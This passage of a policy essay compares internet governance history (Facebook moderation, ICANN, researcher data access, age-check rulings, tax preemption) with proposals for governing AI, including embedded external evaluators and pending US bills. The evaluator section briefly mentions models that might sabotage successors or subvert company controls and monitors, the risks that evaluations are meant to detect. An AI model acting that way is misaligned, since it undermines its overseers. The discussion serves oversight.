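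Egeland had no good way to appeal, because Facebook then let users challenge the loss of an account or page but not the removal of a single post. Facebook also suspended him. When Norway's largest newspaper, *Aftenposten*, reported on the case and put the picture on its own Facebook page, the company asked the paper to remove or blur the image, then deleted it before the editor had replied. The editor published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the front page. Prime Minister Erna Solberg also posted the photograph, and Facebook deleted her post. Later that day, 9 September, Facebook gave in, citing the picture's historical importance. It announced a wider exception for newsworthy posts the next month.

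The outcome was sensible, but few users can get a prime minister to take up their case. Klonick compares the platforms to governments because they have rules, people who apply them and ways of revising them, but their users have no vote and little right to be heard. Facebook has since added appeals for individual posts, and in 2020 an Oversight Board began taking cases. The Board's ruling on a post binds the company, but its advice on the rules does not. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and three months later the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure.

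American legislatures can't easily change these rules either. In 2021 Texas barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida barred them from banning political candidates. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion pages and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve the political balance it prefers.

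The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do and applies none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI model to remove hateful posts and the model determines what is hateful. Her question is becoming more important because platforms are replacing human moderators with AI, as Chinmayi Arun points out in *Restricting Platform Creep* (2026). European law regulates platforms' procedures more than their rules. Since 2024 platforms have had to give reasons for removing a post, and larger ones must hear appeals, so Egeland would now get an explanation and a review without needing front-page coverage.

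### Why ICANN lasted

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the best lasting example of internet self-government. To find a site such as example.org, a computer turns the name into a network address. It starts with the root, a master list of who runs .org, .com, .uk and every other ending. Two people can't both own example.org, so someone has to keep the lists consistent. ICANN coordinates the root and makes many of the rules for names.

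Milton Mueller's book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) describes how ICANN left American control. Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the dispute, summarised it in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*. In the mid-1990s a few computer scientists ran the naming system and ended up deciding questions about trademarks and competition. The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the United Nations' telecommunications agency to take over, so it asked the internet community to form a non-profit corporation, which became ICANN. Jon Postel, one of those scientists, chose the first board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", in Mueller's words, and ICANN began work in 1998.

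Mueller and other critics wanted users to elect ICANN's board, and the Commerce Department agreed that ICANN needed a membership. ICANN delayed the election and cut the number of elected seats. When voters chose several of its critics, the rest of the board shut them out of decisions, and ICANN then replaced the elections with comment periods and working groups. This looks a lot like Klonick's account of Facebook, with many ways to be consulted but no way to remove the people in charge.

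ICANN did have an outside authority it could not ignore, the US government, which kept the final say over changes to the root because few people trusted ICANN. Other governments objected that an organisation supposedly independent of states had one state above it, and they pressed this objection at a conference in 2012. The next year Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Mueller says that control of ICANN had played no part in the surveillance, but the scandal made American control much harder to defend. The US government agreed to give up its final say if ICANN first became accountable. New bylaws gave the groups that make up ICANN's community the power to reject its budget and remove directors. Senator Ted Cruz warned that the change would hand the internet to Russia and China. The change took effect on 1 October 2016, and no such takeover followed.

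In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former Google DeepMind policy chief, offers ICANN as a hopeful example for AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of her book and two others, objects that ICANN handles an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Its procedure for trademark complaints supports him. A company that wants someone else's domain name must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can only cancel the name, transfer it or leave it alone. No comparable test exists for deciding whether a picture of a naked child is journalism, as Facebook's moderators had to do.

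ICANN has also kept its job narrow. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked it to revoke .ru, and ICANN refused, saying its role was technical and neutral. It probably would not have stayed independent for long if it had begun to punish countries.

Several other conditions helped. Everyone who uses the internet wants one consistent set of names, so a company gains little from setting up a rival root that few computers would use. ICANN can enforce its rules easily through contracts, because the businesses that run and sell domain names depend on their place in the system. Fees on those names pay for its work. The US government also would not give it independence until it had reformed.

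ICANN also remains subject to law. In 2019 a private equity firm agreed to buy the non-profit that ran .org for more than $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a charity registered in the state, urged it to refuse consent to the sale, and two weeks later it did.

AI developers have no such shared root. A company that rejects a common safety rule can still train and sell its model, and may win customers from rivals that follow the rule. Judging whether a model is safe is also much harder than checking whether two domain names are the same. Mueller doubts that purely private institutions can impose hard rules on AI, and he admits that consultation favours specialists and businesses, who have the time to take part. Even so, he prefers the optimism of the 1990s to today's faith in regulation, because he thinks states cause many of the problems they claim to solve.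 ICANN's history partly supports him, but it also shows a state using its power well.

### Access that companies can take back

Outsiders can't hold a platform to its promises if they don't know what happens on it. Belli recalls that around 2017 social media companies began giving researchers internal data. No law in the United States required this, so the companies could stop whenever they liked.

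In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying how political advertisers targeted its users. Thousands of volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw. Facebook said a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act, but a commission official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent such research. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

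Each company had a plausible reason to limit researchers' access to its data. Sharing data costs money and can expose users' private lives, as Facebook had learned when a researcher passed millions of profiles to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But each company alone decided whether its reason was good enough, and researchers' findings often embarrassed it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes that decision away from the company. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator. The researcher must explain how the data will help study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or children, and show that the project is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform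 can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A separate rule gives qualified researchers access to public posts.

Researchers' legal right to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act is slower to use than access offered by a cooperative company, but more dependable when a company is uncooperative. The Act became law in 2022, but researchers could not request internal data under it until October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. X could afford the fine, and paying it would not give researchers the data. But X could not end its legal obligation the way Twitter had ended free access to its data.

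Belli thinks AI companies are where social media companies were in 2017, but AI companies are harder to audit from outside. Researchers can study a social media feed partly by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. If the company doesn't share conversations, researchers have to ask users to donate them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The main form of self-regulation in AI is the safety framework, in which a developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what safeguards it will apply. The developer can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training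 if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but Belli notes that they still choose the tests and judge the results themselves.

Outside evaluators are supposed to check those judgments. They used to get most models just before release, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues is too late. A company uses a model internally long before the public does, and a badly behaved model could sabotage its successor in that time. The danger also depends on things an outsider can't learn by questioning the model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

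The non-profit METR tried a fuller check in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

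In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun doing so with six people from METR. They have company equipment and desks, and can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team can. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

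On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each evaluator gets only those of OpenAI's internal research resources that its agreed task requires, such as source code, training data and copies of a model saved during training. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo have four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether its monitors would detect this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

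The evaluators will publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence that supports a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a serious restriction, because these conversations are one of the main advantages of working in the building. In return, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions affect the report's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal.

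NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. The critics are right about access, because an evaluator with employee-like access can follow up unexpected findings, whereas one with a fixed task must first persuade the company to widen it. Apollo's right to describe what OpenAI withheld is still useful because readers who know about a gap can at least discount the conclusion.

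Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, and the bank can't remove them. No American law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators after the present arrangements end, so the evaluators' position is closer to that of the researchers who relied on CrowdTangle.

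Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another weakness. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an evaluator. Goodfire declined, to its credit, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to soften its criticism.

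### Private regulators with public approval

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system between self-regulation and a government agency. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards for frontier developers and check that developers meet them. Developers could choose which body to join, or join none. If a developer joined one and met its standards, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries. Ball thinks that an agency would adapt too slowly and that competing private bodies would find better methods.

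He argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse. About half of what defendants pay in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used. He imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the ape who sells the water should be liable for everything people ever do with it.

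The comparison suits an open-weight model but not a hosted one, because OpenAI, unlike the ape, can watch what its customers do next and step in. Ball's shield is narrower than the full shield some developers might like. The patient who received a dangerous medication schedule from a chatbot could still sue, because nobody misused the chatbot. The victim of a chatbot-assisted fraud could still sue the fraudster, if the police could find them.

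Ball's proposal also relies on the lawsuits he criticises. A developer has a reason to join only if it fears being sued, so the weaker tort law is, the less the private bodies can demand. A developer that can choose its regulator may also choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities picked and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that soon failed. Like Ball's private bodies, the agencies had official recognition and competed with one another. Ball includes safeguards against private bodies competing to be lenient, but these depend on a government that understands the industry well enough to notice when a body has lowered its standards. If the government does understand the industry that well, much of the argument against a public agency no longer applies.

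Arun is more hostile to private rule-making. Under the heading "Foxes Guarding the Henhouse", she includes self-regulation among the ways not to govern platforms. She argues more broadly that the largest social media and AI companies have power over the press, universities and the debate about how to regulate them. That power weakens the outsiders on whom self-regulation depends. Evaluators are clearly exposed to it when their clients are the companies they evaluate, and university laboratories are exposed to a lesser degree when they need the companies' data or computing power.

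But if these companies can influence legislatures and the debate about regulation, they can influence a public regulator too. Arun recognises the problem and wants to protect regulatory debate as well as create state regulators, strengthen privacy law and change the structure of the industry. These changes would take years. A right of access like the European one is a smaller step that answers part of her objection, because a company could no longer silence a critical evaluator by ending its access. Someone other than the company would still have to pay the evaluator.

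## When to legislate: early rules, delay and temporary exemptions

Evaluators will have a secure right of access to AI companies only if a legislature grants one, and the legislature has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what effects it will have. Once the effects are obvious, so many businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council in 1900 could have planned its streets to limit car traffic but had little reason to. By 1970 the council could see the congestion, but limiting traffic had become much harder because most voters drove to work.

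People cite the Collingridge dilemma to argue both for acting early and for waiting. Collingridge doubted that forecasts would improve much, so he advised governments to prefer policies whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily. Congress unintentionally tested that advice in the 1990s, when it legislated early on indecency, waited on privacy and temporarily exempted internet access from tax.

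### Age checks in 1997 and 2025

The indecency rules that enraged Barlow carried up to two years in prison. A website had a defence if it checked its readers' ages, for example by asking for a credit card or an adult identification number, so the case against the rules depended partly on whether websites could do this. In *Reno v. ACLU*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the trial court's findings that some commercial pornography sites already ran such checks but that most noncommercial speakers could not afford to. A health charity that discussed sex frankly and could not afford the checks would have had to stop or risk prosecution.

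The justices also criticised Congress for making no detailed findings, holding no hearings on the particular problems of these rules, and leaving the word "indecent" undefined. The Court preferred filtering software that parents could install, which the trial court expected to be widely available soon.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a separate opinion that Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined, saw that the finding about age checks might not last. She compared the checks to zoning laws that keep children out of adult shops, and thought software might one day create similar zones online. But she agreed that the Court had to judge the law by the internet of 1997, and that most of the law failed.

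Congress tried again in 1998 with a law limited to commercial websites and a narrower class of material. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the law in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the trial court's findings about technology were already five years old. The majority kept the law on hold and sent the case back for fresh findings. The trial court again favoured filters, and the law was defeated in 2009 without ever taking effect.

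Texas had more success with a 2023 law requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash* puts the fines at up to $10,000 a day, with $250,000 more when a minor gains access. SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* reports that the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in June 2025, holding that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The Court therefore applied a more lenient test than it had in 1997. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, described the earlier laws as bans that offered age checks only as a defence, and observed that 95% of American teenagers now have access to a smartphone. Justice Elena Kagan dissented and, as EFF notes, rejected the premise that the internet had changed in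 a way that mattered.

Technology explains less of this reversal than it seems to. The 1997 finding was that charities and hobbyists couldn't afford age checks, and the Texas law doesn't cover them. Commercial pornography sites could already check ages, at least crudely, when the Court decided *Reno*. Texas won largely because it wrote a narrower law and persuaded the Court to apply the easier test.

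The old finding is also still partly true. In 2024 Mississippi passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. The law professor Gregory Dickinson notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and that Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Age checks have become practical for companies that can pay for them, and courts could err by extending the Texas ruling to sites that can't.

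The trade association that lost the case told The 19th (2025) that the Texas law had failed to keep minors away from sexual content, while the industry that sells age checks calls them effective. David Lang and colleagues (2025) provide more neutral evidence. In states with such laws, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, but searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks rose by 24%. The data don't show how much of this change came from children and how much from adults who disliked showing identification.

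The early law did little lasting damage. A court blocked its indecency rules four months after Clinton signed them, and they were gone within a year and a half. Section 230, part of the same Act, has lasted three decades. People whose speech a law restricts can sue to overturn it, but those who think a legal protection has become too generous usually have to persuade Congress.

### Waiting for industry to protect privacy

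On 1 July 1997, five days after the *Reno* ruling, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of a group led by Ira Magaziner. It said the private sector should lead and any necessary rules should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". On privacy, it backed self-regulation but warned that the government would come under pressure to step in if industry failed.

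The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then surveyed about 1,400 websites in 1998 to measure how industry was doing. Most collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites told visitors anything about what they did with it. By 2000, 88% of a random sample had posted some disclosure, but only 20% at least partly met all four of the commission's standards, which were to give notice, offer a choice, let people see their data and keep it secure. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. In 2001 a new chairman withdrew the request, preferring to enforce existing law.

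This was a fair test of waiting, with a stated condition and a measurement, which showed that self-regulation had fallen short. But the Framework did not require anyone to act on the result. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. By 2025 about twenty states had such laws, but Congress had not passed one. A federal bill cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, then stalled when Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. Congress had made its task harder by waiting, because it now had to displace state laws that people valued as well as business models built on personal data.

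Congress legislated early on some internet issues. In 1998 it passed a law requiring websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and told the FTC to write the detailed rules. The FTC has since updated them to cover data such as location and photographs. The law was narrow and adaptable, and it has survived. Its main weakness is that many sites only asked users to state their age, so a nine-year-old could join Instagram by lying.

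### Did restraint build the American internet industry?

Supporters of the 1997 approach credit it for the success of Google, Amazon and Meta, which have no European equivalents. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that American law made Silicon Valley's success possible by limiting companies' liability for users' posts and for copyright infringement, and by leaving privacy rules weak. European companies faced a general data protection law from 1995 and a stricter one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from 2018.

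There is good evidence that European privacy rules had drawbacks. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) used survey responses from 3.3 million people who had been randomly assigned to see or not see online advertisements. After European countries restricted tracking, advertisements there lost about 65% of their effect on whether people said they would buy the product. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. They estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value people place on privacy.

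These studies show that the rules made European markets less attractive, but the rules can't explain how the American lead began. Amazon, eBay and Google all existed before the end of 1998, when Europe's first data protection law was only starting to apply. In 2000, the European Union also gave websites that host users' posts a liability shield, although it was narrower than Section 230.

Europe had other disadvantages. A new American company could sell to a whole continent in one language under one set of federal laws, while a Dutch company had to deal with many languages, tax systems and consumer laws. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that funds in the European Union raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. Draghi blamed regulation as well. Anu Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024)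 puts more weight on scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. American law can't be the full explanation either, since it applied equally in Ohio and California. Most likely, light regulation helped an industry that already had large advantages, and privacy rules later widened Europe's gap.

A law passed after a few companies have come to dominate an industry can also strengthen them, because they can best afford to comply. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Google gained share relative to its rivals.

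### The three-year tax break that became permanent

In 1998 Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who had written Section 230, persuaded Congress to pass the Internet Tax Freedom Act. For three years, the act barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online business, though states that already taxed access could continue. Supporters wanted to stop thousands of local governments from taxing a young industry before anyone understood it.

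Shoppers paid no sales tax on many online purchases because of a 1992 Supreme Court decision about mail order, though the Act is often thought to be the reason. The Court held that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. It abandoned this rule in 2018.

The Act also set up a commission of 19 officials and business leaders to study the issue. It reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to make formal recommendations. Congress renewed the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then extended it several times for short periods. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent in a bill about customs enforcement. The seven states that still taxed access had to stop by mid-2020.

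The industry was long past its early years, and there was little sign that it needed the help. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that state taxes on internet access had no statistically significant effect on whether households bought broadband. A temporary law is meant to allow time to gather this kind of evidence, but Congress renewed the ban on these taxes for seven years in 2007.

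An exemption gains defenders partly because its value grows with the industry. About a quarter of American households were online in 1998. If 27 million of them paid $20 a month, a 5% tax would have raised $324 million a year. If 95 million households paid $50 a month, closer to the 2015 position, the same tax would have raised nearly $2.9 billion. By then, letting the ban expire would have looked like a tax rise on almost everyone. Most states had never collected the money, so no school or road depended on it, and few people outside government campaigned for the tax.

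### Overriding state AI laws

The internet tax ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a much broader preemption measure for AI as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, but not general laws. It included no federal safety rules to replace the blocked state laws. The Senate tied the measure to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

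President Donald Trump pursued the same goal by executive order in December. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order relied mainly on lawsuits and the threat to funding. Sen. Chris Murphy's office announced a bill to repeal the order and said the administration had renewed its call for Congress to preempt state laws.

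The case for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California regulates how developers train models, it affects people in Ohio who never voted for its legislators, much as Bavaria's threat to CompuServe affected readers worldwide. But Congress can also learn which rules work by comparing state laws, which reduces the ignorance that makes early legislation risky. State laws may also differ less than companies fear, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

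In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Unlike the moratorium, it would also have imposed federal duties on developers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

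The line between development and use is sensible but hard to apply. A state ban on employers using biased hiring software plainly regulates use. A state ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm seems to as well, but the developer may have to retrain its model to comply. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

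Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the idea in July with their FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the act as a risk-based national framework. The bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, generally left deployment and use to the states.

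By December, the leading bills no longer included preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), so the draft reverses the feature that Carson had objected to.

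The bills differ in how much they would require. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, would rely on independent organisations for testing. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities.

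Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves and must not do so again. The privacy record supports him. But Congress did legislate early for the internet, in 1996, and the result included an unconstitutional law that it had barely studied. Acting early is an improvement only if Congress has learned enough to write a better law.

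None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next. Preemption may also return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws and give Washington the power to block unsafe models.

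Even SAFE AI combines early action with delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay only two to seven months behind the best public models, one as capable as today's best will have been freely available for about a year before most of the rules begin, even if Congress passed them now. Those rules could still govern later, more capable models, which are probably more dangerous.

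### Europe's early start

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and set strict duties for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had no single intended use. The European Union "scrambled to modify" the draft, in CSIS's words, and added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024, and the general-purpose rules began to apply a year later.

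Some of the additions are already becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 was trained with more than that, but the more capable Kimi K2.5 was trained with less. The drafters anticipated this problem and allowed the Commission to change the threshold without a new Act and to designate models below it.

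The high-risk rules, which date from the original proposal, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and some countries had not yet chosen their regulators. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

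Critics can fairly say that Europe legislated before it knew how to apply its own rules. But the delay also shows that it could correct a mistake before the rules did much harm, at some cost to companies that had prepared on time. The delay could still be extended until it becomes permanent, as the American tax ban was, because more companies will depend on AI hiring software when their 16-month exemption ends.

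The AI Act is also a poor explanation for why Europe trails in frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before the Act's rules for models like it took effect. Companies may have invested less because they expected the rules, but Europe already had many other disadvantages, such as scarce venture capital.

### Making laws easier to correct

Legislators can make a decision easier to reverse by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The ban on taxing internet access had one but became permanent anyway. By contrast, the part of the Patriot Act that American agencies had used to collect telephone records did expire, in March 2020, and Congress did not revive it. That power had well-organised opponents, whereas almost nobody campaigned for a tax on internet access.

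Whether a sunset clause works therefore depends on who will want the law to end. The June draft would have kept state AI laws out of force for three years, after which developers would have had a strong reason to ask for three more. State officials and safety groups would have opposed an extension, so this clause had a better chance of ending the law on schedule than the one in the tax ban. It would be safer to let federal law override a state rule only once a federal standard on the same subject is in force, and only while the regulator keeps that standard up to date. Developers who wanted a single national rule would then have a reason to support a good federal standard.

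Review dates have a similar weakness. The commission on internet taxes met its deadline but was split between the interests it represented, and Congress could ignore it. A review has more effect when the reviewer can change the rules, as the FTC did with children's privacy and as the European Commission can with its compute threshold.

Reporting duties deal with the other half of Collingridge's problem, the lack of knowledge. Congress passed the indecency rules with almost no evidence, and a duty to report incidents and test results would give it more evidence for regulating AI. Such duties are also easy to repeal, since they don't dictate how anyone builds a model. But the FTC had good evidence on privacy by 2000 and Congress still did nothing. Reports need to go to someone who can act on them, which is an argument for SAFE AI's early emergency powers.

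Dickinson would mostly avoid new technology laws, and thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". He argues that people respond to an invention with wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting laws, he says, are worse than the general law of fraud, contract and injury, because legislators can't predict how a technology will develop and large companies have more influence over the details than the public does. He also warns of ossification, where the procedure for changing rules is so burdensome that an agency leaves them out of date.

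The age-check cases partly support him. Many states have barred shops from selling pornography to minors since before the internet, and that principle outlasted two federal laws written for the web. General law worked less well for sales tax and privacy. The sales tax rule was written for mail-order catalogues, and for years it gave online sellers an unintended advantage over local shops. Collecting personal data often does too little provable harm to any one person to be worth a lawsuit, even when it affects millions.

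General law also works mainly by making people pay for harm after they cause it. This is adequate when a chatbot libels someone, but no developer could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to prevent one. This is the best argument for testing the most capable models before release, even under rules that will need revision.

There is a serious risk that those rules will become outdated and hard to change. The December proposals leave much of the detail to a regulator, which is sensible only if it can revise its standards quickly. The FTC's children's privacy rules took effect in 2000, and the commission made major revisions in 2013 and 2025. At that pace, an AI regulator that set standards in 2027 would not make major revisions until about 2039.

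## How far the internet is a guide to AI

The guess that an AI regulator would not make major revisions until 2039 assumes that it would work at the pace of the FTC. Much of the debate about AI depends on comparisons like this, which are useful only if the cause of the earlier outcome is also present in the new case.

Governments managed to enforce their laws online because users depended on companies with staff and bank accounts inside the country. Hosted chatbots also depend on such companies, so the same method should work on them. It doesn't carry over to downloaded models, which people can run without such a company. Social networks kept their users because leaving meant losing touch with everyone who stayed. A chatbot user can switch alone, though she may stay because her old assistant remembers her or came with her phone. A right to export her conversations would free her to switch,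 whereas someone leaving a social network also needs a way to reach the friends who remain.

Many comparisons between the internet and AI rest only on a general resemblance between the two periods. The 1990s and the 2020s both had young companies, huge investments and legislators who barely understood the product, but these similarities don't help predict what a particular law would do. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's complaint that governments often respond to new technology with "shallow analogies".

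### One history, two lessons

Supporters of light regulation point to the growth of the American internet industry, while supporters of early regulation point to social media. Chesterman describes a worldwide struggle to deal with social media's harms after two decades of inaction, but he also gives an example of an overly broad law. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. Facebook later used the same law against Power Ventures. A third group draws its lesson from ICANN. Georgia Tech, describing Mueller's book, credits non-state governance with largely shielding the internet from geopolitical pressure.

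These people mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which results matter, and they often judge the results at different dates. Someone judging the 1997 approach in 2007 would have seen Google and Wikipedia. By 2020, they would also have seen Cambridge Analytica.

Neither side can show what would have happened under other rules, because there was only one internet. Testing whether light regulation caused the industry's growth would ideally require dozens of similar countries with policies assigned at random. Europe is a poor comparison, since it differed from the United States in much more than its laws and Europeans used the American services anyway. Narrower questions can be studied with a control group. Chen and Yang could compare students with and without free access to foreign news, and other researchers could switch X's algorithm on and off. The internet's history is therefore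 much better evidence about particular mechanisms than about whether regulation in general works.

### Four technologies compared

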